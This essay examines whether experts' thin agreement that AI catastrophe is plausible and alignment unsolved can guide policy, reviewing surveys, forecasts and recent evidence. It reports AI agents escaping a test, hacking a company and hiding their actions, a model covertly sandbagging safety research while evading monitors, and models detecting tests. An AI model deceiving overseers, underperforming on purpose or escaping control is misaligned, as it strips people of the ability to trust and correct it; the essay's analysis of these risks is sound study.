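# Whether Agreement That AI Catastrophe Is Plausible Is Enough for Experts to Guide Policy

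## The question and the terms it uses

Many experts on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems safe. They disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Governments have started asking them for advice despite these disagreements. Whether the two shared beliefs are enough for experts to guide policy is partly a question about AI and partly a question about expertise in general. Political scientists have studied for decades when and why governments listen to specialists.

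Suppose four AI experts tell a minister that AI could wipe out humanity, but disagree about what the government should do. The first wants an international halt to building more powerful systems, because she thinks a machine that can outthink its makers will escape their control. The second would fund safety research and help the most careful companies stay in the lead, because he expects that a halt would let careless ones overtake them. The third worries more about terrorists using AI than about AI escaping control, and wants tight limits on who can get access to the best models. The fourth doubts that anyone can foresee the route to disaster, and would rather spend the money on hospitals, vaccines and backup power. The minister could combine some of this advice but not all of it, because a government can't stop the careful companies from building more powerful systems and also keep them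 in the lead.

The panel is invented, but some similar events took place in autumn 2026. On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned four AI researchers, then policy staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, then senior officials (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). One of the researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. He told the MPs that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them, according to Koopman's *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said he had heard warnings of catastrophe, "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed, and an admission from officials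 that the government had not decided how or when to act.

### AI catastrophe and alignment

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or harm of comparable scale and permanence, caused by advanced AI. A diagnostic tool that works worse for ethnic minorities does real harm, but on far too small a scale to qualify. A cyberattack that blacks out a country for a month does not qualify either, because the country recovers. A lasting loss of human control over the future could qualify even if most people survived it. The definition does not specify how AI would cause the catastrophe, because that is one of the things experts dispute. A system might act against the people who built it, or people might use a system as a weapon.

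Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue reliably the aims its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not want and may not notice. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, recounts how agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test in the summer of 2026, reached the internet, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they were doing. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that the same agents had earned "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI needed days to find out what had happened. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company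 and not a neutral witness, but the episode illustrates that pursuing aims "reliably" has to include behaving well outside tests as well as on them.

Some writers use "alignment" more broadly. Rough writes of systems "aligned with human values", and Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes models staying aligned with "the commands and values of responsible people". The narrower definition requires only that the system do what its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Under that definition, a perfectly aligned system could faithfully serve a murderous user. An expert whose main fear is misuse can therefore agree that alignment is unsolved and also think that solving it would leave most of the danger in place.

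### Thin and thick consensus

A thin consensus is agreement on two propositions:

1. Advanced AI carries a non-negligible probability of causing an AI catastrophe.
2. No one yet has a reliable method for aligning advanced AI systems.

"Non-negligible" is a low bar, but it still excludes some views. Governments do not plan for an alien invasion, an example from the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and someone who puts AI catastrophe in the same category rejects the first proposition. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent accepts it, as does someone who puts it at 60 per cent. The proposition does not specify a date, a particular system or a chain of events.

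The second proposition concerns what people currently know how to do. Both an optimist who expects a solution within five years and a pessimist who thinks the problem has no solution can accept it. It also does not imply that more research is the remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, says that critical research on managing the risks remains undone. It cautions that it is not claiming scientific progress is sufficient, or even the main bottleneck. It points out that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone were too weak to prevent them. People can therefore agree that a method is missing but disagree about whether finding it matters most.

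A thick consensus includes the two propositions and adds agreement on how the harm would happen and which actions would reduce it. Suppose the minister's four experts all believed that the danger came from systems that hide their aims during testing, that the chance of catastrophe on the current path was between 5 and 15 per cent, and that independent testing before release, backed by a legal power to stop a release, would cut that chance by about half. (The numbers are made up.) The minister would then have a mechanism, a likelihood and a remedy. The mechanism explains why the remedy should work, and the likelihood helps the minister judge how much is worth sacrificing for it. The experts could agree less closely on the likelihood than on the other two, because they could differ by a factor of three on the odds and still recommend the same law.

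Rough locates the disagreements in AI safety in almost exactly these places: what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to mitigate them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, suggests that specialists agree less than outsiders may suppose. Many of the 17 held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected and found the field split on many important questions. The sample is small and the interviews are more than two years old, but they show that some of the disagreement is among people who have thought about the subject.

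Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave similar testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. He said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", Gioino reported. These estimates are for slightly different events, and neither is a probability of extinction, so the two men may disagree more or less than they appear to. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case. Remedies were also in dispute. The council had ten bills before it, and Turner criticised a plan for an industry-funded oversight body from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind when Turner worked there.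 People who resigned from AI companies over the companies' conduct are not a fair sample of AI experts, so surveys are needed to find out how widely experts hold either proposition.

Thin and thick agreement are the two ends of a scale. Experts would fall between them if they agreed on one mechanism among several, or on a remedy for one kind of misuse.

The distinction matters because of a theory about when experts have influence. In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) uses the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy project. The thin consensus contains hardly any causal beliefs, which are beliefs about what produces a problem and so about which actions would change the outcome.

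### Three kinds of influence

"Guiding policy" can mean several things, and experts may manage one of them and fail at the others.

Experts can get an issue onto the agenda, so that officials treat it as something they must deal with. By this measure, the warnings of 2026 did well. The New York hearing was the council's first with all 51 members since 2022, and in London the committee of MPs opened a long-term inquiry. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and went public with his fears, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that development needed to slow down. President Trump, however, has called fears about AI a "hoax".

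Experts can also shape which measure a government chooses. Attention led Trump to sign an agreement with the companies in late September 2026, but its steps were voluntary and it largely left the companies to police themselves. The former insiders who testified in New York a few days later wanted greater oversight. According to Haas, experts gain this second kind of influence by ruling out some options as unworkable, based on what they believe causes the problem, which shortens the list from which politicians choose. He quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

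Experts had less of this influence than the timing of one report suggests. In November 2026, a month after the witnesses testified, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of safety evidence before a model's release. But the committee had already raised compulsory testing and incident reporting in September, three weeks before the testimony, in the questions it published in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The hearing may have strengthened those ideas, but it cannot have been their original source.

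The final kind of influence is making a choice survive an election, a change of mood or a lobbying campaign. Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Conclusion* that epistemic communities' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help to create. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models, is roughly this type of institution, and it has lasted. But an institution can last and still lack the power to do what its founders hoped. The institute is not a regulator, and it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed, does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

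These kinds of influence probably require different things of experts. Saying "this could kill everyone" may be enough to get a hearing, but picking one bill out of ten seems to require some view of what each bill would do. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) supports part of this. It treats AI researchers as an epistemic community and draws on a list of conditions for such a community's success, including a coalition more cohesive and more certain than its competitors. It also notes doubts about whether the experts on military AI were coherent enough to match the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who had a key role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

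### Two senses of "suffices"

The claim that the thin consensus is enough for experts to guide policy can mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

The claim may be about justification, that is, whether agreement on the two propositions gives experts good enough grounds to advise a government and to expect it to take the advice seriously. Someone can answer this without knowing whether any government has ever listened. The answer may depend on how specific the advice is. Advice to "treat this as a serious danger" needs much less evidence than advice to "ban the training of models above this size".

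The claim may instead be that experts' agreement on the two propositions, and on little else, is enough to cause governments to follow their advice. Testing this requires evidence of what governments heard, what they did next, and what else was influencing them at the time.

A government may ignore experts who are entitled to advise it, or follow experts who are not. Haas says explicitly that his approach deals with the political influence experts can have on policy, not with whether their advice is correct, and he accepts that what a community of experts agrees on may not be true. So if his theory predicts that a thin consensus will have little influence, that does not by itself show that the experts should keep quiet, and an argument that they ought to be heard is not evidence that they will be.

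Experts' influence on policy and their justification for guiding it are still connected. Officials want to know what their actions will lead to, and if experts cannot tell them, that may weaken both.

Experts do not make the decisions in either sense. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. One can think the thin consensus is entirely sufficient for giving advice without disputing that.

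### The case for and the case against

Those who think the thin consensus is enough argue that if a harm would be permanent and nobody can rule it out, waiting for experts to agree on a mechanism may mean acting too late. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm, builds on this reasoning. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosophy essay, gives what it calls an "ultra-minimal" argument for worrying about AI safety, which doesn't depend on a detailed account of how things go wrong. On this view, the minister had heard enough to start acting once all four experts had answered the first question.

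Those who think this agreement is not enough begin with the minister's second question. According to Haas, officials facing uncertainty need an account of the processes at work and the likely consequences of acting on them, rather than guesses about the probability of events. The thin consensus provides no such account, and without one a government cannot tell whether a measure lowers the risk or raises it. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes the estimates themselves. Haas also observes that when experts split into rival camps, governments have tended to decide more on political grounds than on technical merits.

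## What AI experts agree on, and how firmly

The dispute over whether a thin consensus is enough assumes that one exists. The usual evidence is a public statement and a handful of surveys, which differ widely in their respondents and questions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first proposition, that advanced AI carries a non-negligible probability of catastrophe. The evidence for the second, that nobody can yet align such systems reliably, comes mostly from how the systems behave.

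### Is a catastrophe plausible?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

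Anyone who signed presumably accepts the first proposition, because it would be odd to make a negligible risk a global priority. But a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, how it would happen or what governments should do. The organisers kept the sentence short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The list of signatories also doesn't show how many experts read the sentence and declined to sign. Some signatories, such as Bill Gates and a US congressman, are not AI researchers.

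A survey can count the people who disagree only if they reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most frequently cited survey. In October 2023, the researchers offered $50 to take part to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

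Nearly every respondent answered two questions about extreme outcomes. In one, they were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. In the other, they gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random.

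| What respondents estimated | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, given machines that outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

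Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. On the first question, 58 per cent gave at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. The thin consensus requires a lower probability than that, so a majority of these researchers held the first proposition in 2023, though a large minority may not have. Grace and colleagues concluded that no strong evidence known to all experts makes such an outcome either certain or implausible.

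The third row of the table should make readers wary of the exact numbers. A catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the group that saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high, perhaps because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Numbers this sensitive to wording may or may not be good enough to guide policy, but they show that many researchers did not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe.

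### Objections to the 2023 survey

Some critics think the survey drew the wrong respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell, who had ignored her own invitation, also suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to have their voices heard.

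Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. If the questions about extinction had driven sceptics away, more people would have dropped out. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to join a survey to publicise it.

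This result is good evidence against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the sample, though it doesn't address the missing ethics conferences. But if people who have hardly thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, the median may partly reflect first impressions. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, not necessarily in how those systems might affect the world.

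O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides the variety of their concerns. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 10.6 per cent named malicious use, the most common worry, while 4.0 per cent named alignment and control and 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4 per cent of the people they invited.

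In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents the result as a corrective to media hype. It does correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is implausible, because the researchers were asked about their greatest worry. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

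The two surveys are compatible if most AI researchers regard catastrophe as possible but don't consider it their top concern. Other answers in the 2023 survey fit this reading. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. About 55 per cent thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents were split over the speed of AI progress. For humanity's future, 35 per cent thought slower progress would be better, 38 per cent favoured faster progress, and the rest preferred the current speed.

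Newer answers to the same questions are hard to find. Grace wrote that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that asked 241 AI models one of the questions, still compared their answers with the human answers from 2023.

### What the later studies add

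Field (2025) warns in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that survey results even a few years old may no longer hold, because AI and opinions about it change quickly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, along with some doctoral students and AI safety researchers. Of the 111 who took part, two-thirds were academics and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

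About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but about 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The 77 per cent figure is therefore weaker support for the first proposition than it looks. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. Those views are consistent, since a risk can deserve attention and still get too much of it, but together they fall well short of a warning. Field also left "catastrophic" undefined in these statements, so some respondents may have had in mind something much less severe than extinction.

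More usefully, Field found that people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should worry. Field calls these clusters of correlated answers the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views, but does not report how many respondents belong in each. Still, the clusters suggest that the disagreement over how much to worry is partly a disagreement over what kind of thing an advanced AI would be.

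Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from ignorance. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their main goal is. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it may exist because people who find the risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it. When Field had respondents read a passage about AI, usually a warning about its dangers, their opinions barely changed.

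*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had experience identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, they estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

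On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if governments and organisations took no further measures. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. "Catastrophic" meant at least 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates far below 1 per cent for 2030. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

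The panel agreed least about extreme outcomes, the subject of the first proposition, even though its members work on AI risk and could read one another's reasons over two rounds. Their expected severity for most risks clustered around "substantial", defined as fewer than 100 casualties or up to $100 million in losses, but they differed sharply over how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale. They also disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about familiar harms with a track record, such as cybercrime.

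The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England, commissioned a series of reports summarizing expert opinion. The latest is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In announcing it, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, and that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely.

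The report's contributors found that capabilities which could undermine human control had improved in testing since January 2025. They also found that the evidence was still insufficient to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities would scale up to a loss of control. The first proposition therefore still holds, because a danger that nobody can rule out is plausible, but the findings don't support anyone's particular estimate. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) explains that the report aims to inform policymaking and makes no specific policy recommendations, so their absence isn't evidence that the contributors tried to agree on remedies and failed.

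### Experts who reject the first proposition

Field cites Yann LeCun as an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the extinction statement came out. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave one of his reasons in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, where they argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. In their view, humans have this drive because their ancestors competed to survive, and a machine won't acquire it just by becoming clever.

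Believers in instrumental convergence reply that a machine might seek power as a means to finishing its task. Almost any task is easier for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a system good at planning might seek both. AI researchers are divided about this. About half of Field's respondents expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. In the 2023 survey, respondents judged how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent rated below 50%.

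Other sceptics doubt that AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. One of Field's respondents wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI, and only 27 per cent of the sample thought existing machine learning methods could produce systems better at science than the best human scientists. This objection depends on the limits of current methods, so it weakens as they advance. Another respondent accused people who extrapolate from past progress of ignoring that a trend can level off. Others thought talk of rogue AI distracts from companies that use AI unethically, or from slow damage to society through fake news and inequality.

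Most of these reasons count against AI escaping human control. They are much weaker grounds for ruling out people using AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen, because an AI with no goals of its own can still help someone who wants to kill on a vast scale. An expert could accept everything LeCun and Zador say about the drive to dominate and still accept the first proposition. To reject it, the expert would also have to think that AI will never give enough help to someone planning mass murder, or that society will always be able to contain the damage.

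Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think the real world will limit how fast AI can improve. In November 2025, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI advancing explosively. Both sides agreed that rapid improvements in AI capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic if they happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but they don't treat the danger as negligible.

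### Does a reliable alignment method exist?

The joint essay addresses the second proposition more directly. Its authors all agree that alignment "has not been solved when it comes to current AI systems". They expect AIs to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests fail to detect, and they recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. Their definition of alignment includes human values as well as the intentions of developers and users, but systems whose faults escape testing would also fall short of a narrower definition based on those intentions alone.

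With only six signatories, the essay would be a very poor survey, but it is valuable because of who signed it. At a workshop, the group looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and was surprised to find none. They still disagree about what follows from alignment being unsolved. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI systems will help manage the effects. Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment indispensable.

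None of the surveys of AI researchers included a question on whether a reliable method exists. The closest question in the 2023 survey was how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, and 57 per cent of respondents called it harder or much harder. Only 20 per cent thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. These opinions are three years old, and experiments on recent systems are better evidence.

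Some of that evidence is discouraging. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as AI capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when it was presented as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, but the model neither refused nor did its best, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model showed almost no gap. OpenAI found that the gap widened during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but could not identify the exact cause.

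This is a small effect on a particular kind of task, and nobody was harmed. It matters because a company with full access to its own model could neither reliably catch the behaviour nor fully explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related difficulty, that some models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model may know it is being tested. The OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test in summer 2026 had also scored reasonably well on alignment, according to Kokotajlo.

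Other work shows that alignment methods are improving. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in "Teaching Claude Why" that they had trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The training cut the models' own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different task. A reliable method would need lessons to carry over like this, since developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet. But when the researchers trained a model directly on cases that resembled the test, its score improved while its behaviour in separate audits did not, so a developer who looked only at the score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

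In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this kind of work scales up, the second proposition could become false sooner than it would through human effort alone. For now, the result covers failures that researchers already know how to measure. They could not have measured the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed until someone noticed it.

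The broader reviews also don't point to a finished method. According to Inside Privacy, the international report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. Eliminating all failures is a demanding standard, but a relevant one when a single failure could be irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists verifying that a system works as specified among the areas that still need research.

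### Which proposition has better support

The second proposition is better supported, because it describes the present and a single reliable method would refute it. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to announce such a method, but OpenAI has instead published a failure that it can't fully explain. People who disagree about much else in AI agree that the problem remains open.

The first proposition is a judgement about an event that has never happened. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey accepted it, as do many of the most eminent researchers. But the figures vary with the wording of the questions, the best survey is three years old, and specialists disagree most about the extreme outcomes. The view is widespread, but it has serious dissenters, so "consensus" is a generous word for it. Many of those who hold the view also don't regard catastrophe as their main concern about AI.

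The better-supported proposition, that alignment is unsolved, implies less by itself. Nobody has a reliable method for writing large programs without bugs either, and few people worry much about it. Unreliable alignment could lead to catastrophe only if AI systems became capable enough, and people gave them or let them take enough power, for a failure to be irreversible. Experts who agree that alignment is unsolved still disagree about whether those conditions will be met.

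## Whether such uncertain probability estimates can guide policy

A government weighing AI catastrophe against other dangers will want to know how likely it is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several public estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun says disaster is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

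Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built an argument on a similar complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI, and conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

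### Past cases, theories and judgement

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call these similar cases a reference class, and extinction caused by AI has no good one. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. Extinction by AI is much less like any past event.

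A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin world agriculture. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Some AI forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and even the right figure for computation wouldn't show whether people could control the machine.

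The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and the most elaborate attempt to collect it was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and about three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less.

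The participants had four months to discuss the risks and were given incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events might soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

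### What later forecasts show

A follow-up study brought together 22 people with opposed views for longer. Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects, described it in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments, but their estimates had barely converged. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement, and the best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

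The two groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the human population, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Both groups therefore saw a danger, and much of their dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. That timing matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year.

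By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because specialists tend to be worse at forecasting. These results don't support that preference, but they don't favour the specialists either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

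The newest figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. This is a looser standard than extinction, so the answers aren't directly comparable with those of 2022. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10 per cent if it can already match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

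Estimates for the whole century therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves in the next few years, which people can observe. Someone who gave a low figure in 2022 partly because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it. But the new figures are still judgements, and no one can check the 2 or the 10 per cent against a record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that once the tournament's medians were public, later forecasters might drift towards them. Newer estimates might then resemble the old ones without confirming them.

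### Why a good record proves little about rare events

A good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster's estimates about elections, even if the forecaster can't explain them, because bad election forecasters are soon found out. This reasoning fails for very rare events because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize people who overestimate how likely those events are.

One common way to score forecasts, the logarithmic score, takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 90 per cent chance scores −0.105 if it rains and −2.303 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

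Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. Anna says 0.01 per cent and Ben says 1 per cent, a hundred times too high. The event almost never happens, and when it doesn't, Anna scores about 0.00995 better. On the rare occasions when it does, Ben scores about 4.6 better. Anna's average advantage per forecast is:

0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.99) + 0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.01) ≈ 0.0095 nats

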